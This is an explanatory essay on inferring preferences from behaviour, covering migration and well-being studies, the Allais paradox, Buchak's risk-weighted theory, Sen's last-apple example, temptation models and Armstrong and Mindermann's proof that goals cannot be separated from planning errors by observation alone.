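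Someone in each of these households had applied to go, so the losers' outcomes show roughly how the winners would have fared at home. About 15% of the winners did not move, and the researchers adjusted for this with the same kind of division as Levitt. Their estimates are far more precise than his because winning the ballot raised the chance of moving by about 85 percentage points, while Levitt's coin raised it by less than nine, even after six months.

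About four years after the move, migration had raised household income by 297%. It had mixed effects on how the applicants felt.

| What applicants reported in 2008 | Average of ballot losers | Effect of migrating |
|---|---|---|
| How often they were happy, from 1 to 5 | 4.33 | down about 0.8 |
| Four other questions on mental health, from 4 to 20 | 12.54 | up about 3 |
| Place on a ladder from poorest to richest, from 1 to 10 | 6.13 | no clear change |
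| Place on a ladder of respect, from 1 to 10 | 6.76 | down about 0.9 |
| How well their income met their needs, from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | up about 0.2 |

The fall in respect is easy to understand, because many of the migrants had been nurses, teachers or public servants in Tonga and started out in New Zealand as farmhands, janitors and labourers. It is harder to explain why they were happy less often, since their combined score on the other four questions, about being calm, cheerful, nervous and downhearted, improved. Stillman and colleagues found no link between migrants' happiness and either their wages or their rank among other Pacific migrants. This doesn't rule out the common theory that migrants become unhappy by comparing themselves with richer neighbours, because they may have been comparing themselves with other New Zealanders.

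The researchers lost touch with 40% of the ballot losers between the two rounds of interviews, but the results hardly changed when they used only applicants interviewed both times. A more important limit is that the migrants moved for work, often with a spouse and children. Someone who goes abroad alone to become a different person may fare differently.

The move clearly succeeded if a migrant's goal was to earn more, but failed if his goal was to be respected. If he wanted both, we would need to know how much respect he would give up for a higher income, and we can't learn that from the lottery.

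### Whether going abroad changes people

Neither Levitt nor Stillman and colleagues measured whether people's values changed. Psychologists have come closer by studying students who spend time abroad, though they have mostly measured the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism.

Zimmermann and Neyer (2013), in *Do we become a different person when hitting the road?*, wanted to separate the effects of going abroad from the differences between students who go and those who don't. They followed about 1,100 German students, a little under half of whom spent one or two semesters abroad. They first surveyed the students before anyone left, so they could compare how much each group changed, and they found that going abroad did affect students' traits.

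This design accounts for differences in how open students are before they leave, but not for openness that was already rising. Suppose students who go abroad gain 0.3 points on a scale of openness while those who stay gain 0.1. The estimated effect of going abroad is then the difference, 0.2 points. But some students may apply to go abroad because they are becoming more curious, and they might have gained the same 0.3 points at home.

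Newer work suggests that the changes are real but limited. Petrova (2026) reports on a study that tracked students' daily behaviour and long-term development. After a year abroad, the students were more agreeable, more curious and less anxious, but their personalities had not changed completely. Their daily behaviour also helped shape how they developed.

Someone's personality can change without their goals changing. Suppose a shy woman has always wanted to make friends with strangers but has been too anxious to speak to them. If a year in Sydney makes her less anxious, she will start going to parties, but she may have the same preferences as before and just be better at satisfying them. Another woman might come home from Sydney equally sociable because she now enjoys company that used to bore her. The two women could have the same scores for extraversion and anxiety, although only the second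 woman's preferences have changed.

The California study provides a little evidence about values themselves. Schkade and Kahneman asked students how important eleven aspects of life, including job prospects, social life and safety, were to well-being, and the answers did not differ significantly between the regions. This suggests that living in California does little to change what students care about. However, they compared different students at a single time, many of whom may not have lived in the region for long.

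Moving might also affect how well people think they know themselves. *The shortest path to oneself leads around the world* (Adam, Obodaru and colleagues, 2018) reports six studies, with 1,874 people in total, of "self-concept clarity", meaning how clear, consistent and stable a person's beliefs about themselves are. In one of the studies, as described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, 296 people rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I seldom experience conflict between the different aspects of my personality". The half who had lived abroad had a clearer sense of themselves than those who had not.

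People with a clear sense of themselves may be more willing to go abroad. To test this, a study of 261 more people compared 136 who had lived abroad with others who had definite plans to. The comparison helps, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely, because some people who plan to go never do, and someone about to leave her home and job may feel unusually unsettled. How long people had lived abroad also mattered more than how many countries they had lived in, although people who feel sure of themselves might stay away longer.

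Adam and colleagues think that living abroad makes people ask which of their values are their own and which they absorbed from the culture they grew up in. If so, a woman who moves abroad to become a different person may instead find out what she already valued. But she would probably also say she had discovered values she already held if she had in fact changed and come to think of her new values as her true ones. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people tend to think they have now become who they will always be, so feeling sure of who she is now doesn't show that she was the same person before she left.

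### Three ways to reach the same answer

Suppose a woman rates her life at 6 out of 10 before she moves to Sydney and at 7 two years later. To see what the extra point could mean, imagine that only her friendships and her work matter to her, each scored out of 10. Before the move, her friendships scored 8 and her work scored 4. She cared about them equally, so her overall rating was the average, 6.

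She may have chosen well by her old values. In Sydney, her friendships are worth 6 and her work 8. She still cares about them equally, so her life is now worth 7.

Or her values may have changed. Her friendships are worth only 3 and her work 8, which comes to 5.5 with the equal weights she gave them when she left. But she now weights friendship at 0.2 and work at 0.8, so the total is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.

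It is also possible that she uses the scale differently. Her friendships would then be worth 3 and her work 8, and she would still care about them equally. She would have rated this life 5.5, the average of the two, when she lived at home and compared herself with old friends who had houses and families, but she rates it 7 in Sydney because she now compares herself with lonely newcomers in shared rooms.

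| Why she answers 7 | Friendships | Work | Weight on friendships | Her life by her old values and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She got more of what she wanted | 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Her values changed | 3 | 8 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Her use of the scale changed | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

A researcher who sees only the 6 and the 7 would record the same improvement in every row. But the first row is the only one in which the move was a success by the standard she had when she left.

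We could learn more by asking her to rate her old life again now that she lives in Sydney. If only her circumstances have changed, she should still give it 6. If she now cares mostly about work, she should give it 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8. If she has become 1.5 points more generous with the scale, she should give it 7.5. This test depends on her remembering her old life accurately and having become more generous with the scale. If she had become stricter, she would rate her old life lower, just as she would if her values had changed.

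Something like this seems to have happened to the Tongan migrants. The men placed themselves about three-quarters of a step higher on the ladder from poorest to richest than they remembered being in Tonga. But the migrants as a group placed themselves no higher than the ballot losers, whose ratings show roughly where the migrants would have been if they had stayed. Stillman and colleagues suggest that the migrants rated their old lives lower after seeing New Zealand. The ladder covers a wider range for someone who has lived among richer people. The migrants may therefore have been much better off than before by their old scale, even though the average shows no change.

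Friends' ratings can partly check whether people who move have only changed how they use the happiness scale, because a friend who stayed at home has had less reason to change how she uses it. Some of Levitt's participants named a friend or relative whom he could also survey. Six months after an important decision, people who had made a change rated themselves about 1.3 points happier than those who had not, and their friends' ratings showed a gap of 1.4 points. This makes it less likely that they were only using the scale differently. But few of these decisions were about moving, and a friend may simply believe what the mover tells her. She also can't tell whether the mover is happy by the mover's old values or by new ones.

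Whether people go back is also evidence. If only the woman's use of the scale has changed, she still prefers her old life at 6 to her new one at 5.5, so she should return if she can easily resume it. In the other two cases she should stay. Of the 101 migrant households that Stillman and colleagues interviewed in 2005, only one had moved back to Tonga by 2008. This suggests that most migrants preferred to stay in New Zealand, even though they were happy less often there. Some might have preferred their old lives but been unable to return to them because they had given up jobs and settled their children in new schools.

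To find out whether a mover who stays has kept her old values, we would need to know how she made trade-offs before she left. A researcher could ask her how much pay she would give up for a free evening with friends, then ask her again two years later in Sydney. A much lower figure would suggest that her values had changed, if her income and her friends were about as good as before. That condition would be hard to meet, because most people move to change their income, their friends or both.

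## How the same choice can be read as sensible or mistaken

A driver who takes a risky trip to save $5 may care little about his life, or he may value it highly but underestimate the danger. Whether we call his choice sensible or mistaken depends on what we assume he believes. But even people who agree about what someone believes can disagree about whether the person's choice makes sense, because they describe the outcomes differently or make different assumptions about how the person decides.

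### Two choices that money alone can't explain

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that challenge expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents them as lotteries with prizes of up to $5 million. We can picture each lottery as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
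|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In a separate choice, most also prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, because the first option makes them millionaires for certain.

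No utility function over money allows both preferences. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers A to B must have

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

Taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

Someone who prefers D to C must have

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

Taking 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

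0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

This contradicts the result for A and B. Rabin showed that only an absurd utility curve could explain why people refuse small bets, but no curve can explain this pair of choices. This is because tickets 12 to 100 in the table pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice, and without them the two choices are identical.

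The same pattern appears with smaller sums. In a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people could take $2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. According to *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, 82% took the certain $2,400. The gamble was worth $2,409 on average, so they gave up an average of $9 to avoid a 1% chance of getting nothing.

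### Adding disappointment to the outcome

If people who choose A and D want only money, at least one of their choices is a mistake. But someone who picks C and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows that she turned down a certain million. Her disappointment is part of what happens to her, so some decision theorists include it in the outcome.

Suppose getting nothing is worth 0 to her, $1 million is worth 10 and $5 million is worth 13. Then A scores 0.10 × 13 = 1.3 and B scores 0.11 × 10 = 1.1, so she picks A. If getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worth −30, C scores

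0.89 × 10 + 0.10 × 13 + 0.01 × (−30) = 9.9

D scores 10, so she picks D. She has maximised expected utility both times.

With these utilities, the disappointment must lower her utility by more than 20 points, twice what the million is worth to her. It could be much milder for someone who only just prefers A to B. If $5 million is worth 11.1 points, for example, any disappointment that lowers utility by more than 1 point is enough. We can't tell from the two choices whether she would feel disappointed at all.

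### Caring more about the worst case

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the same choices without adding anything to the outcomes. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, she argues that people's wants and beliefs alone don't determine how they should choose between gambles. People must also decide how much weight to give the worse possible outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss for two cups or none. One of them can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk getting none. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only if a second cup is worth less to each drinker than the first, which is false of the one who wants to avoid the risk.

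Buchak's formula starts with the worst outcome and adds the value of each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance gets a weight of only 0.25. The coin toss for two equally enjoyable cups is then worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the drinker takes the one certain cup. With the same r, and utilities of 0, 10 and 13 for the money, the Allais options score

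A: 0.10² × 13 = 0.130

B: 0.11² × 10 = 0.121

C: 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × (13 − 10) = 9.831

D: 10

She therefore chooses A and D, and disappointment has nothing to do with it.

Critics object that someone who follows this formula will make plans and then abandon them. Suppose she intends to choose D, and a friend offers to tell her first whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, C and D pay the same. If it is, she must choose between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The gamble now scores (10/11)² × 13, or about 10.7, so she takes it. That amounts to choosing C, which she ranked below D before the draw. If she can foresee this, she should refuse the information even though it is free.

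That seems a real drawback, though it is not obvious that a rational person must always want free information. Philosophers also dispute how well the theory handles the Allais choices, and Buchak (2017) defended it on this point in *Replies to Commentators*.

Her formula belongs to the same mathematical family as some that psychologists use to describe probability weighting. An economist who sees a person treat an even chance as less than a half could therefore use the same equation to say either that the person mishandles the odds or that the person reasonably cares more about the worst case.

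### The last apple

A description of a choice can also leave out its social context. At the end of a dinner, a guest declines the only apple in the fruit basket, although she would like it. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the second apple reverses her choice between taking an apple and taking nothing.

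A dinner guest might take an apple when the basket holds two, but take nothing when it holds only one. Her choices look inconsistent if her only goal is to get an apple, but they make sense if she thinks it rude to take the last one. The economist Amartya Sen used this example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) to argue that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

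Distinguishing "the last apple" from "an apple" isn't enough, because the guest might happily eat the last one if her host put it on her plate. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, pointed out that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. If we describe the outcome she avoids as taking the last apple for herself, her behaviour maximises a utility function, but we could only find that function because we already knew something about manners.

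### Explaining a change of taste without changing tastes

People can also look inconsistent because they want different things at different times. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as fixed and much the same for everyone, and tried to explain such changes in other ways.

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people combine market goods with time and skill to produce the things they want for their own sake, such as the appreciation of music. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner 1 unit of appreciation and an experienced listener 4 units. If an hour of their time is worth $20, a unit costs the beginner $20 and the experienced listener $5. The experienced listener enjoys more music because it has become cheaper for her to enjoy, even if she cares about it no more than she used to. Stigler and Becker call the skill she has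 built up "consumption capital".

They explain heroin addiction in a similar way. Past use reduces the euphoria a user gets from a given amount. If he is reluctant to give up much euphoria, he will use more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria, even though his taste for euphoria hasn't changed.

On this theory, a woman who moves to Sydney may behave differently without having become a different person. Suppose an hour with her old friends is worth 4 points to her. An hour of surfing is worth 1 point for the first two years, while she is learning, and 5 after that. If she gives up a weekly hour with her friends to surf, she loses 3 points a week for two years and gains 1 point a week afterwards, so she breaks even eight years after she starts. This calculation counts every year equally, as Stigler and Becker think someone with truly stable preferences would.

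A 25-year-old could therefore have good reason to go and an 80-year-old good reason to stay, even if they have the same tastes. Stigler and Becker use this reasoning to explain why a lasting change in people's surroundings affects the young more than the old. Older people have skills that suit their old surroundings and fewer years to benefit from new ones.

If this is right, the mover doesn't need to decide how much weight to give her future self, because her present and future selves share a utility function. This explanation works well for surfing, but it is less convincing if she comes to despise a way of life she used to admire, because getting better at surfing doesn't explain why she would look down on friends who stayed at home. She may have built up some other kind of capital that explains it, but our only evidence for that capital might be the behaviour it is meant to explain.

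Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their assumption directly, and they ask economists to judge it by how useful its explanations are. In the mover's case, a visit home would help distinguish between the two explanations. If she has only gained new skills, she should enjoy an hour with her old friends about as much as before, provided the friendships haven't faded. If her tastes have changed, she may be bored.

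### Giving in to a treat

All these explanations assume that a person chooses what she most wants and that we only have to describe her wants properly. We could instead keep the description simple and change our assumption about how she decides.

Suppose a woman is walking towards a treat worth 6 to her. If she leaves it, she will get something worth 10 three steps later. She divides the value of each reward by 1 plus the number of steps until she gets it, like the walkers in Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's model.

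| Steps before the treat | Value of the treat | Value of the later reward | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 10/9 = 1.11 | Later reward |
| 4 | 6/5 = 1.20 | 10/8 = 1.25 | Later reward |
| 3 | 6/4 = 1.50 | 10/7 = 1.43 | Treat |
| 0 | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 | Treat |

She would not change her mind if she discounted at a constant rate. For example, if each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 10%, the later reward would be worth about 1.2 times as much as the treat however far away she was.

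If her goal is the one she had when she was five steps away, eating the treat is a mistake that loses her 4 points. If only what she wants at the moment of choosing matters, it isn't a mistake, but her goal has changed within a few steps.

She may also have had one goal throughout. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) follows work in neuroscience in treating a decision as the product of two systems. One suggests an action, and the other can override it, but only with effort. Suppose resisting a treat right in front of her takes effort worth 5 points. Waiting is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, so eating the treat, which is worth 6, is the better choice. If she could have known how hard it would be to resist, her only mistake was planning to wait.

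Or she may be perfectly patient but have only a hazy idea of what distant rewards will be like. If she allows for this by dividing her guesses by the same factor, 1 plus the delay, she will make the same choices on average. In that case, she eats the treat because she can't tell how good the later reward will be.

We could test some of these explanations by offering to remove the treat before she reaches it. If she knows that she gives in to temptation, she might pay us to do this. If she only has a hazy idea of the future, she won't expect to change her mind, so she has no reason to pay. But someone who finds it tiring to resist would also pay, so we could not tell from her response whether eating the treat was a mistake.

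### The walker at the farther donut store

An observer usually has to guess both what a person wants and how she decides. In one episode that Evans and colleagues created, a walker could eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two donut stores. One store was slightly nearer to her starting point, and the other was beside the shortest route to the café. She set off along that route, then turned aside and ate at the farther donut store.

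Suppose a woman walking toward a café stops at a store to buy donuts, although a nearer donut store was open. She may have set out for the café and given in to temptation, when she should have kept walking. She may have wanted donuts all along and not known that she could have had them sooner at the nearer store. Or she may have liked the farther store's donuts better, in which case her choice was sensible.

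When the researchers set their model to assume that the walker knew the area and that the two stores were equally good, it produced two likely explanations. Either she chose her steps largely at random, or she failed to foresee that she would be tempted. Temptation can explain her route only if she prefers the café to donuts by a moderate amount. The woman with the treat, for example, would not have preferred the later reward from five steps away if it had been worth less than 9 to her, and she would have walked past the treat if the later reward had been worth more than 24.

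The researchers compared the model's inferences with people's. The 120 people who rated temptation as the best explanation knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen her choose the café twice. In another experiment, people had neither clue and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained the walk to the farther store, and 40 explained a long detour to the café. They favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. The model ranked the same three explanations highest and also gave temptation less support, because temptation requires the utilities to fall within a narrow range.

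In a third comparison, 50 people saw the three episodes in which a walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once. Evans and colleagues report that 54% of the answers favoured the café, close to the model's probability of 59%. But the margin of error is 7 points either way, so people may have been evenly divided. An equal split would still mean that many of them didn't simply count her visits, since she ate donuts more often.

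The walker might also be new to the area. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that methods for inferring preferences usually assume that a person already chooses about as well as she can. They studied how an observer could infer the preferences of someone whose choices improve over time. They proved that some methods come with guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

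If a newcomer to Sydney eats at the same bad café for a month, she may like it or may not have found a better one. Her choices a year later would normally be better evidence of what she wanted when she arrived, but living in Sydney may have changed her tastes by then.

### A number, a rude seller and a bad taste

In *Three anchorings*, Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could learn human preferences, compares three influences on what people will pay for chocolates. In the first, an experimenter asks people for the last two digits of their social security number, then whether they would pay that amount for the chocolates, and finally what they would actually pay. The digits influence the price they name. Armstrong also expects people to offer less if the seller is rude or if the chocolates taste disgusting.

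In all three cases, one detail changes and so does the price. Yet almost everyone would call the influence of the number a bias and the influence of the taste a preference. People would probably disagree about the rude seller's influence. Armstrong suggests that people agree as much as they do because they have similar models of how they and others think.

Part of the explanation may be that people would disown some influences if they noticed them. If we told a buyer that her social security number had added $10 to her offer, she would probably want to lower it. If we told her she had offered $10 less because the seller insulted her, she might reply that she meant to. This seems a sensible way to distinguish the cases, but it relies on what she says as well as what she pays. She may also disown an influence only because it embarrasses her.

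In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (2021), Armstrong showed how little we can learn from prices alone. He imagined a bidder at a chocolate auction whose rules reward people for bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". Suppose, for illustration, that she bids $6 for milk and $4 for dark, but bids $1 more if the auctioneer has just mentioned a high number and $1 less if he has just mentioned a low one. At least three kinds of bidder would behave this way.

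| What milk is worth to her | What dark is worth to her | How the words affect her bids | Why she follows the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 | No effect | It biases her |
| $6 | $4 | No effect | She enjoys naming prices close to numbers she has just heard |
| $4 | $6 | "Sweet" adds $2 and "sour" takes off $2 | It biases her |

The bidder in the last row makes the same bids as the others even though she prefers dark chocolate.

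We could let her choose the number the auctioneer mentions. If she enjoys matching numbers, she should ask for a low one, because she can then match it and pay less. If she knows that numbers bias her, she should ask for the price she would have bid anyway. Armstrong replies that we can interpret her choice only by assuming other things about her, such as that she wants to keep her money. He relies on a formal proof that observation alone can't supply such assumptions.

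Even the number's influence might come from a sensible way of deciding. Suppose a buyer starts from the number she has just heard, which is $8 away from what the chocolate is worth to her, and each round of thought halves the gap. Each dollar of error costs her 25 cents on average, and each round of thought takes effort worth 60 cents. Her total cost is $2.00 with no thought, $1.60 with one round and $1.70 with two. She should stop after one round, even though her price is still biased $4 towards the number, because a second round would cost her more than it saved.

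### When any conduct maximises something

If we can always add detail to an outcome, we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. The philosopher John Broome illustrates the problem with a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle. Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could be mountaineering, but not if he could be in Rome, so he counts staying at home as a different outcome in each case.

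If we accepted this defence every time, no set of choices would violate transitivity. The defence sounds reasonable, but the candidate who swapped contracts with his dean until he was $60 poorer could use it too.

Broome answers that some differences don't justify a preference. In one version of his rule, we may treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. In another version, we may list them separately, but a rational person must be indifferent between them unless the difference gives her a reason to care. The guest probably passes this test, since it is reasonable to avoid being rude, and so does the woman who chose D, if she would really be disappointed. The chocolate buyer fails if her only reason for paying more is that the price is close to her social security number. If she enjoys the match, she has a reason, but we need some evidence that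 she enjoys it.

Broome uses this rule in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009) to argue against moderate followers of David Hume. Hume believed that no preference is irrational by itself, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans agree, but add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Broome thinks this position is unstable. If moderate Humeans put no limits on how people describe outcomes, they can't call any combination irrational. If they do set limits, they have to say that it is irrational to prefer one outcome to another when the difference doesn't matter, which means that a single preference can be irrational.

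*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the moderate Humeans by arguing that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the person, and can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. This may save their position, but it doesn't help an observer work out which description to use.

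The philosopher James Dreier suggested asking whether Maurice himself cares about the connection between staying at home and the climb he turned down. His preferences are rational if he does, but not if he hadn't noticed the cycle or doesn't care about the connection. This leaves the decision to Maurice, whereas Broome's rule requires someone else to judge what is worth caring about. An observer from a place where nobody minds who takes the last apple, for example, might think the guest had no reason to leave it and call her inconsistent.

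Adding detail also creates options that nobody could ever offer. To give a utility to "nothing, after turning down a certain million", we have to compare it with other outcomes in all sorts of gambles, including one that gives Allais's chooser that outcome for certain. But if she was certain to get nothing, she can't have been disappointed by a gamble she hoped to win.

### Testing an explanation on new choices

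We can fix a description in advance and see whether it predicts choices we haven't yet observed, instead of judging which differences are worth caring about. A description that treats every occasion as unique fails this test. If "home on the first Tuesday in May" is an outcome of its own, we can't use Maurice's past choices to predict what he will do that day.

Explaining choices by disappointment can lead to a testable prediction. Suppose the woman who chose A and D learns that she will see which ticket wins, and that A and B use the same tickets. If she chooses A and ticket 1 wins, she will know that B would have made her a millionaire. If she dreads that knowledge, getting nothing on ticket 1 is worth −30 under A as well. A then scores 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0, less than B's 1.1, so she should switch to B. If she instead dreads having turned down a guarantee, she should stay with A, because B never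 guaranteed her anything. She should also stay with A if she follows Buchak's formula.

Predicting a choice correctly doesn't always show whether it was a mistake. As Evans and colleagues point out, a model might predict a daily smoker's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values. We might find out whether he wants to quit by offering him a pill that would remove the craving. If he takes it, he probably wants to quit. If he refuses, he may be happy to smoke, or he may have given in to the craving again.

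## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Every test like the smoker's pill leaves some rival explanation possible, and no number of tests would rule them all out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out the person's goal from that knowledge alone.

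### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, the machine learning term for a goal, scores each action in each situation. The planner is the procedure that turns the reward function into actions, and it contains all of the person's good sense and biases. An observer sees only the actions.

The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including those that will never arise, so watching for longer would add nothing. Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour, because for any goal we can define a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the goal. A man who always takes the stairs, for example, might have the goal of riding in lifts and a planner that makes him take the stairs anyway.

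Some other gaps in our knowledge of goals are less serious. The scores in a reward function, like utilities, have no fixed unit, but this is harmless. Several goals may also lead to the same actions in one setting, but if the person chooses perfectly, we can usually tell the goals apart by watching him in other settings. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises because we don't know how well he chooses, and we can't find out by watching him in new settings.

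### Three accounts of one driver

Suppose a driver leaves his seat belt off in town but wears it on the motorway. Most people would say he wants to live, finds the belt a nuisance, and underestimates the danger of driving in town. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other accounts, which can reproduce any behaviour.

One explanation of a man's behaviour makes him a perfect planner. His reward function gives 1 point to whatever he actually does and 0 to everything else, and he always picks the action with the highest score. A second explanation makes him perfectly perverse. Whatever he does scores −1, everything else scores 0, and he always picks the lowest score. The third gives him a fixed habit and no goal. Every action scores 0, and he follows the same routine whatever the scores are.

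| Account | Belt off in town | Belt on in town | Belt off on motorway | Belt on on motorway | How he picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest score |
| Perverse planner | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest score |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fixed routine |

All three accounts predict exactly the same driving, but how we should help him depends heavily on which account is right. If he is a perfect planner, we should leave him alone. If he is perverse, we should make him wear the belt in town and take it off on the motorway. If he has only a habit, nothing we do can make him better or worse off. If the ordinary account is right, we should tell him how dangerous town driving is.

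The perfect planner resembles an assumption that economists often make, that people know the odds and choose optimally. An analyst who insists on this assumption has to conclude that driving without a seat belt is worth something to the people who do it, and that an adviser should preserve it. He must treat lottery tickets and purchases prompted by advertising in the same way. Allowing for laziness, bias and ignorance is more realistic and lets him avoid these conclusions, but each allowance lets more goals fit the same behaviour, which makes it harder to tell what people want.

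The analyst could fairly reply that driving without a seat belt isn't always a mistake. The driver may hate the feeling of the strap, and nobody has shown that he shouldn't care about that. We call his choice foolish because we think he wants to live much more than he wants to be comfortable, and we believed that before we looked at his driving.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

We could reject the perverse planner because it is far-fetched. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around just as general relativity predicts. Because this theory and general relativity make the same predictions, no observation could favour either, and the choice between them hardly matters in physics. Such choices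 matter a great deal when we infer goals, because accounts that agree about what the driver will do can disagree completely about what would be good for him.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for everything our driver would do is 1,000,000 characters long. Any correct account consists of a planner and a goal that together produce this behaviour. We can turn a program for the account into a program for his behaviour by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the goal. If that instruction takes 50 characters, no program for a correct account can be shorter than 999,950 characters.

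The three strange accounts come very close to this limit on how short an account can be. For the habit, we take the program for his behaviour and add an instruction to follow it whatever the goal. For the perfect planner, we add a rule that gives 1 point to whatever the program produces and an instruction to pick the highest score. The perverse planner needs the same additions plus two minus signs. If the additions for each account take about 100 characters, all three accounts are within about 150 characters of the limit.

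The ordinary account is probably longer, because it has to reproduce the same behaviour and also specify where the driver goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of irrelevant numbers that influence what people will pay for goods. A full account would have to include how susceptible each person is and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Much of this information also seems to come from whoever is judging the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same conduct. In another study, people disagreed about which of Allais's choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A verdict on the driver's mistakes may therefore depend on the judge's culture and what they have recently heard. This argument is reasonable but not a proof,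 and Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim as a conjecture.

We can show without the conjecture that simplicity is not a reliable way to tell a goal from its opposite. The ordinary account is that the driver wants to live and plans well. If we reverse both parts, he wants to die and plans so badly that he usually stays alive. This reversed account predicts every trip correctly and is only a few characters longer.

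A few extra characters may still matter, however, because each extra binary digit halves an explanation's initial probability under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability. Twenty extra digits therefore make an explanation about a million times less likely. Whether the reversed account is penalised this way depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the ordinary account is the single character 0. They assume a "reasonable" language, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

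NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, published the reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer objected that the draft set no upper limit on the extra length, so "among the simplest" could cover an enormous number of accounts. The reviewer also thought the draft hadn't justified its assumption that the ordinary account adds a lot of complexity to the behaviour itself, but found the authors' reply convincing. Another reviewer complained that the draft made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans.

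The worry about length seems justified if we want to know how probable each account is, but it weakens the negative conclusion less, because nobody has given a reason why the shortest account should be the one we would recognise. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. If we also penalise slow programs, the habit account still scores well, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. If we require the goal and the planner to be equally complicated, we exclude all three accounts, but we could still build one that combines a habit in town with perfect planning on the motorway.

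### How much an adviser could lose

Suppose a driver doesn't wear a seat belt, and an adviser must decide whether to fit his car with an alarm that makes him wear one. The driver may want to be safe but underestimate the danger, or he may know the danger and prefer to drive without a belt. His behaviour would be the same in both cases.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a proof that the adviser can't do well in both cases, when the driver wants safety and when the driver doesn't. If the adviser fits the alarm with a probability of 70%, he is right 70% of the time in the first case and 30% of the time in the second. The two figures add up to 100% whatever probability he picks, so he is wrong at least half the time in one of the cases. A longer driving record of the same kind doesn't change this.

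Decision theorists call the driver's loss from wrong advice regret, meaning the gap between what he gets and the best he could have got. If a belted trip is worth 1 point and an unbelted trip −1 point to a driver who wants safety, and the reverse to one who doesn't, either driver can lose at most 2 points per trip. When the adviser makes him wear the belt on 70% of trips, a driver who wants safety averages 0.4 points, 0.6 below the best possible. A driver with the opposite goal averages −0.4, 1.4 below the best possible. The two losses add up to 2 whatever the percentage of belted trips, so one of them is always at least 1.

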